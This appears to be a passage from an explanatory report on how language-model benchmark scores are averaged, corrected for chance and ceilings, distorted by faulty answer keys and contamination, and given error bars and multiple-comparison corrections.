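On MMLU-Pro, the macro average is 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than the average over all questions for all three models, so they tended to do worse in the larger categories. This difference is large enough to distort a comparison between models whose scores use different averages. The older Llama 3 70B has a macro average of 55.0, 1.2 points above Llama 3.1 70B, but changing the type of average changes Llama 3.1 70B's score by 1.8 points.

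On MMLU the gap is smaller and changes sign between models. The 8B model's micro average is 1.1 points below its macro average, while the 405B model's is 0.2 points above. No fixed correction can therefore convert one average into the other. The conversion requires the accuracy and number of items for each subject.

The label on an average can also be wrong, as it probably is for the card's MMLU-Pro scores for the instruction-tuned models. The card lists 48.3, 66.4 and 73.3 as micro averages, but Meta's evaluation notes give the micro averages as 47.0, 65.1 and 72.2. The card's figures are most likely macro averages, because they are 1.1 to 1.3 points higher, much as the macro averages are for the pre-trained models, and the notes state that Meta reports macro averages unless it specifies otherwise.

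### Leaving categories out

An evaluator who runs only some of the categories gives the rest a weight of zero. HELM Lite's MMLU score covers abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy, according to Mai and Liang. Together, these five subjects have 514 items, or 3.7% of the test. All are in STEM or the social sciences, so a model could get every question on law, history, philosophy and medicine wrong without lowering its score. Micro and macro averages hardly differ for these five, because four have 100 items and econometrics has 114.

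Leaving out some subjects can be reasonable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) looked for the parts of a benchmark that best separate better models from worse ones, relative to the random variation in scores during training. For MMLU, a set of 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full set of 57. A developer who wants to know which of two training methods works better might well prefer those 16. But they were selected for how well they separate models, regardless of their importance, so the resulting score poorly reflects how much a model knows across all of MMLU.

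### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, one model leads in *every* category but has the lower overall accuracy. The law and algebra example is not a case of it, because each model led in one category and the weights determined which lead counted for more. People sometimes use the term more loosely, for any reversal caused by averaging.

This cannot happen if the evaluator scores both models on the same items with the same weights. If A's accuracies are a₁ to a_K and B's are b₁ to b_K, A's overall lead is:

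w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_K(a_K − b_K)

If A leads in every category, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive too. This holds for the micro average, the macro average and any other set of weights.

The proof fails if the category weights differ between the two models, which can happen when evaluators drop unanswered items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard items, and the evaluator scores each model only on the items it answered.

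| | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 69 of 120 (57.5%) |
| Model B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 98 of 120 (81.7%) |

Model A scores 5 points higher than model B on easy items and 10 points higher on hard ones, but 24 points lower overall, because easy items have a weight of one-sixth in A's overall score and five-sixths in B's. If the two categories had equal weight for both models, A would lead by 72.5% to 65%.

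The evaluator could instead count unanswered items as wrong. A would then score 19% on easy items and 50% on hard ones, against B's 90% and 8%. B would still lead overall, by 49% to 34.5%, but there would be no paradox because A would no longer lead on easy items. However, the category scores would then mix how often a model answers with how often its answers are right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives conditions that rule out a reversal. One is that the ratio of the two models' denominators is the same in every category, so their weights would match even if A answered half as many items as B in each. Another is that one model's worst category is better than the other's best. Neither holds in the example, where A's worst category is at 50% and B's best is at 90%. The entry also cites simulations in which the chance of a reversal in random tables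 was no more than about 3%, but it adds that this figure depends on how realistic the sampling is. Random tables may not be realistic here, since models don't leave items unanswered at random.

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why ordinary accuracy is safe from Simpson's reversal, in which a model that is better in every category scores worse overall. The paper treats many scores as one sum divided by another. The denominator for accuracy counts every item, whatever the model does, whereas the denominator for precision counts only the items the model flagged. Dropping unanswered items makes the denominator for accuracy depend on the model too. The paper also discusses why the reversal surprises people. A model that is better in every category must be better on average under any one mixture of categories, and people easily forget that the two models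 may have different mixtures.

Unequal denominators are common. In Berriche and colleagues' audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, for example, Llama 3.3 gave no readable answer to more than 60% of the items on one test. If the missing items are mostly from one topic, dropping them changes the weights a lot. *WeightBench* ran most of its models on all 42 tasks but GPT-6.1-sol on only 38, because the other four take so much computing time. Unless the missing tasks count as zero, that model's overall score has different weights from the others'.

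The problem is greater for averages across benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the possible scores were available. With so many gaps, two models' plain averages would often cover quite different tests. An evaluator can make the weights equal again by comparing two models only on items that both answered, although those items may be easier or harder than the full test.

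### Is any weighting neutral?

Either micro or macro averaging can look neutral, since micro averaging weights all items equally and macro averaging weights all categories equally. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of how to evaluate audio models, gives the usual argument for macro averaging, which is that tasks with more items should not dominate the ranking. Its 40 tasks cover the main aspects of conversation, so weighting them equally lets each aspect contribute.

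The strength of that argument depends on the list of tasks. MMLU has four computing subjects (college and high-school computer science, computer security and machine learning) and two psychology subjects. Computing therefore counts twice as much as psychology in the macro average, but psychology counts nearly three times as much in the micro average, because its two subjects have 1,157 items and the four computing subjects have 412. The item counts depend partly on which free questions students could find online, and the subject counts depend on how the benchmark's designers divided up the fields, so neither ratio reflects a judgement about the importance of the two fields.

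The two averages are robust to different changes in the benchmark. If the designers split professional law into contracts, torts and criminal law, the micro average would stay the same, but law would have about three times as much weight in the macro average. If they instead added 1,500 more law questions of the same kind, the macro average would barely change, but law's weight in the micro average would almost double.

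*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that adding a near-duplicate task can reverse a ranking based on macro averages. In its example, models A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is almost a copy of the third, on which C does very well and A badly, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which puts C first and A last.

Several researchers have tried to calculate weights that keep duplicate tasks from counting extra. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and splitting weight among similar ones. Lin and Lin use a version of this idea. They add up each benchmark's similarity to every benchmark on the list, including a similarity of 1 to itself, and weight the benchmark in inverse proportion to the total. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others each get half the weight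 of a benchmark that is unlike all the rest. If the two near-copies in Balduzzi and colleagues' example shared a weight in this way, A would again be first and C last.

Lin and Lin tested their method by listing some benchmarks several times. With complete copies, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under the calculated weights and 1.95 places under equal weights. Both methods predicted about equally well how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The calculated weights reduce the effect of duplicates, but there is no evidence here that they produce a more accurate ranking when there are none.

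These methods also involve choices. Lin and Lin judge similarity from written descriptions of the benchmarks, and a different measure would give different weights. Two similar benchmarks may also deserve more weight than one, since the second provides new evidence. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate weights from the scores themselves, by finding the equilibrium of a game in which one player chooses models and the other chooses tasks. Adding exact copies makes no difference, but the weights depend on which models are in the table, so a new model can change the scores of the old ones.

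Equally weighted categories may still influence a comparison unequally. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a simple average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. If every model scores between 95% and 97% in one category and between 30% and 80% in another, the second will largely determine the ranking. Differences in chance level between categories have a related effect.

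Equal weights are still a reasonable convention, because they are easy to understand and an evaluator who commits to them in advance can't adjust them later to favour a particular model. But the convention can still give psychology half the weight of computing for no good reason.

### Weights based on use

An evaluator can choose weights to suit a stated purpose. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) proposes weighting each category by its expected share of use, estimated from usage logs or other data on the questions people ask. A firm that would use one of the two models above for law 95% of the time and algebra 5% would get a weighted accuracy of 61.5% from A and 63.8% from B. A tutoring company with the opposite mix would get 88.5% from A and 60.2% from B.

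Gans shows why the difference between an average category and an average use matters with the example of a bridge that has a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. The covariance identity applies here too, with length as both the size and the quantity being averaged. The variance of the lengths, 9, divided by their mean, 5, gives the extra 1.8 metres.

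In Gans's model, the spans are gaps between the points an AI system's knowledge covers, and its errors grow with the size of the gap. An evaluation that counts every gap equally then understates the errors users encounter, by a factor of two if those points are scattered at random. This result assumes that people's questions fall evenly across the space, and so often land in the large gaps. If developers concentrate on the most common uses, models may be better where use is heaviest. The covariance would then have the opposite sign, and users would encounter fewer errors than the macro average suggests.

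Usage shares are hard to estimate because companies rarely publish their logs, and someone has to sort real requests into MMLU subjects. Weights based on usage can also hide a model's weaknesses. People who have learned that a model is bad at law stop asking it about law, so law would get little weight in the overall score. Different groups of users also need different weights, which is why Gans suggests publishing separate scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding.

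Weighting categories by how often people ask about them also ignores how much harm a wrong answer does. Gans recommends giving more weight to areas where errors are more harmful. Suppose a user of the two models has equal numbers of law and algebra questions. Weighted by frequency, A leads by 75% to 62%. If a legal error is ten times as harmful as an algebra error, law gets ten-elevenths of the weight, and B leads by 63.6% to 62.7%. The ranking then depends on an estimate of harm that two careful people could easily disagree about. If a legal error were only seven times as harmful, A would still be ahead.

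An evaluator can publish the accuracy and number of items for each category so that readers can make that estimate themselves and apply their own weights. HELM's full MMLU leaderboard gives the accuracy for all 57 subjects. But reweighting can't account for tasks that the benchmark doesn't include. If a law firm gives professional law 95% of the weight, the score still mostly measures how well a model answers multiple-choice law questions, even if most of the firm's lawyers would use the model to draft contracts.

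## Why a percentage point means different things in different categories

A weighted average treats a percentage point as the same unit in every category, but the score expected from random guessing varies. Guessing averages 50% on true-or-false questions and 10% on questions with ten options, so a score of 55% is poor on the first and respectable on the second. The highest reachable score also varies, because some categories have more mistakes in their answer keys than others.

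### Correcting for chance

The chance level, c, is the accuracy expected from random choice. If one option is correct, it equals one divided by the number of options. The chance-corrected score puts accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and a perfect score is 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

| Accuracy | Options | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 50% | 20% |
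| 40% | 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 10% | 33% |

The formula assumes that a model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks at random from all the options. If it answers a share k of the questions without guessing, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the corrected score. On this assumption, 60% with two options and 40% with four both mean that the model answers 20% of the questions without guessing.

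Test-takers can often rule out some wrong options without being able to identify the right one. If a model rules out two wrong options on every four-option item and picks at random between the other two, its accuracy is 50%, or 33% after correction for guessing, although it never narrows an item to one option. If it rules out two wrong options on every ten-option item and picks at random among the other eight, its accuracy is 12.5%, or only 3% after correction. In general, ruling out r of m options on every item gives a corrected score of r / ((m − r)(m − 1)). The correction therefore doesn't make categories with different numbers of options fully comparable.

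A model can also score below chance if the distractors match a misconception it has, such as subtracting 25 from 100 to count the numbers from 25 to 100. Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 15% with four options becomes −13%, which can't be the share of answers the model knows.

A benchmark's chance level depends on how many options each item has. Random guessing scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro, rather than 10%, because some of its items have fewer than ten options.

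Correcting for chance can change the order of the models in an average over several categories, but it cannot change their order within one category, where every model faces the same chance level.

### Normalised scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, from 2024, corrected scores for chance before averaging them across its six benchmarks. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard rescaled each score so that the random baseline became 0 and the maximum became 100. Scores on tests with written answers, such as the competition problems in MATH, stayed the same because their random baseline was already zero.

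The chance level cancels out when two models are compared on the same benchmark. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the difference between their normalised scores is:

(a₁ − a₂) / (1 − c)

A one-percentage-point lead in accuracy therefore becomes 1.33 normalised points on GPQA (which has four options), about 1.11 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on MATH. In an equal average of these three benchmarks, normalising would raise GPQA's share of the weight from 33% to 39% and lower MATH's to 29%. Hugging Face pointed out that normalising can be seen as changing the weights.

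Normalising also changed which tests looked hardest. By raw accuracy, models averaged lowest on MATH and MMLU-Pro. After normalisation, they averaged lowest on MATH and GPQA, because most models at the time scored close to chance on GPQA. Llama 3 70B's normalised GPQA score was 19.67 before instruction training and 4.92 after it. Those scores correspond to accuracies of about 39.8% and 28.7%, so a 15-point gap on the leaderboard was an 11-point gap in accuracy.

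Hugging Face gave an example in which normalising reverses a ranking. Model A gets 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B gets 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average by 26 to 25. A's 52 normalises to 4, so its normalised average is 2. B's 40 is below chance and would normalise to −20, but Hugging Face treats it as roughly zero, which gives B an average of about 5 and puts it ahead. Without that floor, B's average would be −5 and A would still lead.

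The example therefore relies on a second decision, to treat any score below chance as bad luck. That is reasonable for a short test, but on a two-option test with 1,000 items, a guesser would almost never score as low as 40%, so such a score would point to a misconception or a faulty readout.

In *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, a member of the leaderboard's staff said that they normalise scores only for display. So someone who reruns the same test with the LM Evaluation Harness will see the raw accuracy, which can look like a much better result.

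### Ceilings

Correcting for guessing matters less as accuracy rises. GPT-6 Astra's score on GPQA Diamond falls only from 96.3% to 95.1%. At that level, the main problem is that models have almost no room left to differ.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page (2026) shows that the top models now have similar scores. On September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The top 17 models were within about three points of each other, or six of the 198 questions. The test separated earlier models easily, with o3 at 84% and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 54%. Vals AI, an independent tester, no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

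The highest MMLU-Pro score that Artificial Analysis lists is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 89.5%. Both models date from late 2025, and the firm dropped the test from its main index soon afterwards, so the list may understate what the best models of late 2026 would score.

When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond too, it added harder tests, including GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. The top three scores it reported on GDP.pdf were 33.2%, 28.2% and 26.2%, a spread of seven points, compared with one point for the top three on its GPQA Diamond page. If the two tests were averaged with equal weight, GPQA Diamond could barely affect the order of models like these.

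A small gap near the ceiling may still matter to users. A model that scores 96% makes a third fewer errors than one that scores 94%, while a model that scores 52% makes only 4% fewer than one that scores 50%. Someone who relies on the answers without checking them might care more about the first difference. But this comparison assumes that the answer key is correct. If 2% of the items have wrong keys and the 94% and 96% models both miss all of them, their real error rates are about 4% and 2%, so the better model makes half as many errors.

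### Wrong answer keys

If a share e of a category's items have the wrong key, a model that knows every answer scores only 1 − e. A model that guesses still scores c, because a random pick is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. With the know-or-guess assumption from above, the expected accuracy of a model that knows a share k of the answers becomes:

accuracy = c + k(1 − e − c)

The table shows how much accuracy a model gains, in percentage points, when it learns the answers to another 10% of the items.

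| Category | Knows nothing | Knows everything | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Four options, 10% of keys wrong | 25% | 90% | 6.5 |
| Four options | 25% | 100% | 7.5 |
| Ten options | 10% | 100% | 9.0 |

Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers in each of two four-option categories and guesses the rest at random. It would score 85% in a category whose answer key is correct and 77% in one where a tenth of the key is wrong. A reader could easily mistake that eight-point gap for a weakness in the second subject.

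The share of faulty questions varies a lot between subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the study that produced MMLU-Redux, used 14 experts to check a sample of MMLU and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. In virology, the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked, including one whose listed answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as recording C where the source had B, and others were more complex, such as missing context. A model with perfect knowledge of virology could probably still score above 43%, because it would match the answer key on some faulty questions.

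These figures describe MMLU as first released and don't apply to tests built from it, as *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) points out for MMLU-Pro.

Whole benchmarks can differ as much as categories do. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items in the Arabic benchmarks used to test the model. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of a test about culture to 18.2% of a medical test. At least two judges considered the answer key wrong for about half of the removed items. Translated tests were especially vulnerable because translation can change which answer is correct.

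### Finding faulty items with models

Expert review is expensive, so researchers try to narrow down which items to check. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used statistical methods to flag suspicious items in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged items had problems. A simpler method is to look for items on which strong models give the same answer, but that answer differs from the key.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU items. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models chose the same non-key answer on 69 items. The researchers reached a verdict on 63 of these and found the key wrong on all of them. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

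MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 errors, so the models' agreement revealed 29 new ones. But the models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the 5,406 items. Adding the 29 new errors to those 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the items.

The method may be less reliable on harder tests, where models are more likely to share a gap in knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* treats agreement among models against the key as a reason to review an item, not as proof of an error. Its hand check of three GPQA Diamond items found one with independent evidence of a wrong key, one that was ambiguous, and one that listed the same distractor twice. GPQA Diamond is so small that one wrong key lowers the highest reachable score by half a percentage point, which is about the gap between the leading models' scores.

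A model can also review the answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 612 medical questions, then rated their keys and objected to 136 of them. A second reviewer, instructed to defend each key, rejected 11 of the objections, which left 125 flagged questions. Some had an equally defensible alternative answer or an outdated key, which is a particular risk in medicine.

Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all 12 models in the study by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had been tied were now 0.3 points apart. Some of the increase was inevitable, because the audit concentrated on questions that all 12 models had missed or on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing many of these would raise scores even if their answer keys were right. The stable ranking suggests that faulty answer keys can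 lower every score without changing the ranking much, at least when the models are far enough apart.

### Contamination, shortcuts and writing errors

A question can have a correct answer key and still be flawed. The model may have seen the question during training (contamination), or the options may give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for these two problems and for bad writing.

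To detect contamination, the tool searches Google for the question together with its correct answer, and GPT-5 judges whether any of the pages contains the item in nearly the same form. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count. This check can show that a model could have memorised the item, but not that it did.

To detect shortcuts, the tool shows three models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. It flags the item if they get the answer right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. If it does match, Balepur and colleagues assume the models worked out the question from the options, which they consider less of a problem.

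To find writing errors, a model checks each item against 19 rules that educators use, such as putting numerical options in order and making every distractor plausible. An item that breaks two or more rules counts as seriously flawed.

The detectors are useful but imperfect. The contamination check agreed with human labels on 71% of the test cases, compared with 54% for labeling every item contaminated. For shortcuts, GPT-5 agreed on 82%, compared with 64% for labeling every item sound. The best single model for writing errors also agreed on 82%, but labeling every item sound would have reached 74%. Because each item goes through 19 checks, a few false alarms can push a well-written item over the limit of two.

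Balepur and colleagues then ran ten models on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and compared accuracy on flawed and sound items. Each pair of figures in the table lists accuracy on flawed items first. SuperGPQA tests many subjects at graduate level, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Found online / not found | Shortcut / none | Two or more writing errors / fewer |
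|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85% / 75% | 76% / 80% | 77% / 83% |
| ARC | 90% / 87% | 85% / 88% | 86% / 89% |
| SuperGPQA | 47% / 48% | 53% / 47% | 45% / 57% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% / 78% | 60% / 78% | 77% / 93% |
| Mean of all benchmarks | 78% / 76% | 73% / 77% | 75% / 84% |

Accuracy was lower on badly written items than on the rest in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds. HellaSwag couldn't be compared this way because every item broke at least two writing rules. Bad writing may confuse models, but long or complicated questions may both break more rules and be harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of bad writing from that of difficulty.

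The evidence on contamination is weaker than the averages suggest. Models did better on items found online in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and slightly or moderately worse in the other eight. MMLU's ten-point gap could reflect memorisation, but the questions people copy onto flashcard and tutoring sites may also be easier or more standard. More direct evidence comes from Hugging Face, which reported that some instruction-training datasets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

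Contamination can distort category scores if some subjects' questions are more widely available online than others', but it doesn't necessarily change rankings. The ten models kept the same order when Balepur and colleagues removed the items found online, and when they removed the items with shortcuts. But removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Random samples of the same size changed the order less.

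Repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. The tool found more than one correct option in 22% of MMLU-Pro's items, compared with 10% of MMLU's, even though experts had reviewed the extra distractors. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but "does not change", which means the same thing, is listed as a wrong option.

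Subject knowledge doesn't help a model choose between two such answers, so it can only guess which one the key marks as correct. If the 22% were accurate and the model picked evenly between two correct options, its highest expected score on MMLU-Pro would be about 89%, close to the best published results. The closeness may be a coincidence, because the detector makes mistakes and a model may have learned which wording test writers prefer. Still, a 10% error rate on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily reflect gaps in a model's knowledge.

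Having models rewrite the items didn't solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA items, giving them a list of the writing errors in each item. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

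## What the accuracy of a single category can show

Even if every answer key is right, a category's accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. Another 100 abstract algebra questions from similar sources would probably give the same model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. Suppose a model would get a share p of that pool right. Its mark on a random item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean mark is p. The variance of the mark, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is:

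p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent marks add up, so the sum of n marks has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed accuracy in its place. With enough items, the observed accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time, which gives the usual 95% confidence interval. For a model that scores 80%:

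| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (abstract algebra) | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 2.8 | ±5.6 |
| 1,534 (professional law) | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.3 | ±0.7 |

It takes four times as many items to halve the interval.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to claims about generalized accuracy, such as the claim that a model is good at algebra.

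Treating the questions as a random sample is also an assumption. Students collected MMLU's algebra questions from free online sources, and the standard error doesn't account for any differences between these questions and the ones a user would ask.

### Small categories and scores near 100%

The usual confidence interval works badly for small categories and for very high or low scores. If a model gets all 20 items in a category right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. If it gets 97 of 100 right, the interval runs from 93.7% to an impossible 100.3%.

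Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for an accuracy a and z = 1.96 is:

centre = (a + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

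The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed score, and the interval never goes beyond 0% or 100%. For 97 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, and for 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, it gives almost the same range.

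On GPQA Diamond, a score of 95% has a Wilson interval of 91% to 97%. The scores of the top 17 models on Vals AI's list all fall within that interval. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because the models answered the same questions.

### Two models on the same items

Suppose two models take the same 100-item test, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
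| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 2 | 18 |

Model A scores 80% and model B scores 70%. If they had taken different tests, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be √(4.0² + 4.6²), or 6.1 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from −1.9 to 21.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Miller recommends a paired calculation instead. Let dᵢ be A's mark on item i minus B's mark on the same item. Then:

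paired standard error = √(variance of d / n)

Here d is +1 on 12 items, −1 on two and 0 on the other 86. Its mean is 0.10 and its variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, so the standard error is 3.6 points. The interval runs from 2.9 to 17.1 points, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong, so an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores.

McNemar's test, which uses only the 14 items on which the models differ, gives a similar result. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 12 to 2 or more lopsided would happen 1.3% of the time.

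Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test (paired standard error 0.7) but trails by 3.1 points on a programming test (standard error 2.1) and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages (standard error 1.7). Only Galleon's lead is clearly more than chance, although counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

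### Related items

These formulas assume that the items are independent, and often they aren't. MGSM's 2,500 items, for example, are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that solves a problem in French will probably also solve it in German. If all ten versions of a problem always got the same mark, the test would have only 250 independent items, and the true standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times what the usual formula gives.

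Real cases fall between full dependence and none. Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences, where a cluster is a group of related items:

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different items in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall accuracy, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get related items right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the usual one on MGSM and three times on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

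The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were also unreliable on small tests. The score for a category of 100 questions about 20 passages could therefore be much less precise than a score from 100 independent questions.

### Noise from items, answers and prompts

A model that writes its answers can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a mark into two parts:

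total variance = variance between items + average variance between answers to the same item

Suppose one model always gets the same 80% of items right, and another has an 80% chance of getting each item right. Both have a total variance of 0.16. The first model's variance comes entirely from differences between items, so running the test again gives the same score. The second model's variance comes entirely from randomness in its answers, so averaging many runs would remove it.

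NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two tasks on which the models it tested averaged about 83%. One task consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results on each question were more consistent in the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

Wang measured these parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models were tested on the same items, the noise from their answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of items, because pairing the results item by item cancels most of the item noise but none of the answer noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the scores of two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging several answers per task reduced this to 8 points, and doing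 both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

The balance between answer noise and item noise depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. On one code-reasoning test, Wang found that answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn answer noise into item noise, which repeated runs can't remove.

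Miller also calculates how large the true difference between two models must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. For a test of 198 items, under plausible assumptions about their difficulty, the difference must be 13.2 points if each model answers every item once and 7.5 points if it answers ten times. The same formula gives 18.7 and 10.6 points for a category of 100 items, and few leading models differ by that much in a subject.

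The prompt is another source of error, and adding items doesn't reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much scores vary with the prompt, the temperature and the model that does the grading. In two applications, rating the safety of replies and the ideology of texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

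Those applications used language models as graders, and disagreement between graders was the largest source of error in the safety ratings. MMLU can be scored without such graders. In Messing's test of three models on 200 MMLU items, the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter and led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. The usual standard error is therefore a fair estimate of the uncertainty in a multiple-choice score only if the answer format reliably produces replies that can be scored.

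### Comparing many categories and models

An evaluator who compares two models in all 57 MMLU subjects runs 57 tests. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If the models were equally good in every subject and the tests were independent, the expected number of false findings would be 57 × 0.05, or about three. The chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁷ = 94.6%

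So a report that one model is "significantly better" in three subjects may contain nothing but chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 57 subjects, a difference in any one subject would count as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) were below 0.09%. The 10-point lead in the example above has a p-value of 1.3%, so it would not count as significant if it were one of the 57 tests.

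A strict threshold also misses real differences. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) compare the methods on a programme for premature babies at eight sites in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. Seven sites showed a significant effect without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with a limit on the false discovery rate.

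Rankings of models have the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a table of nine models' MMLU scores. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, on a test of 14,042 questions. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which does this, might have found some of the three gaps significant.

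*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small models using item-level results on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The corrected count depends slightly on the method, because one of those three pairs fell just short of significance under another reasonable statistical model.

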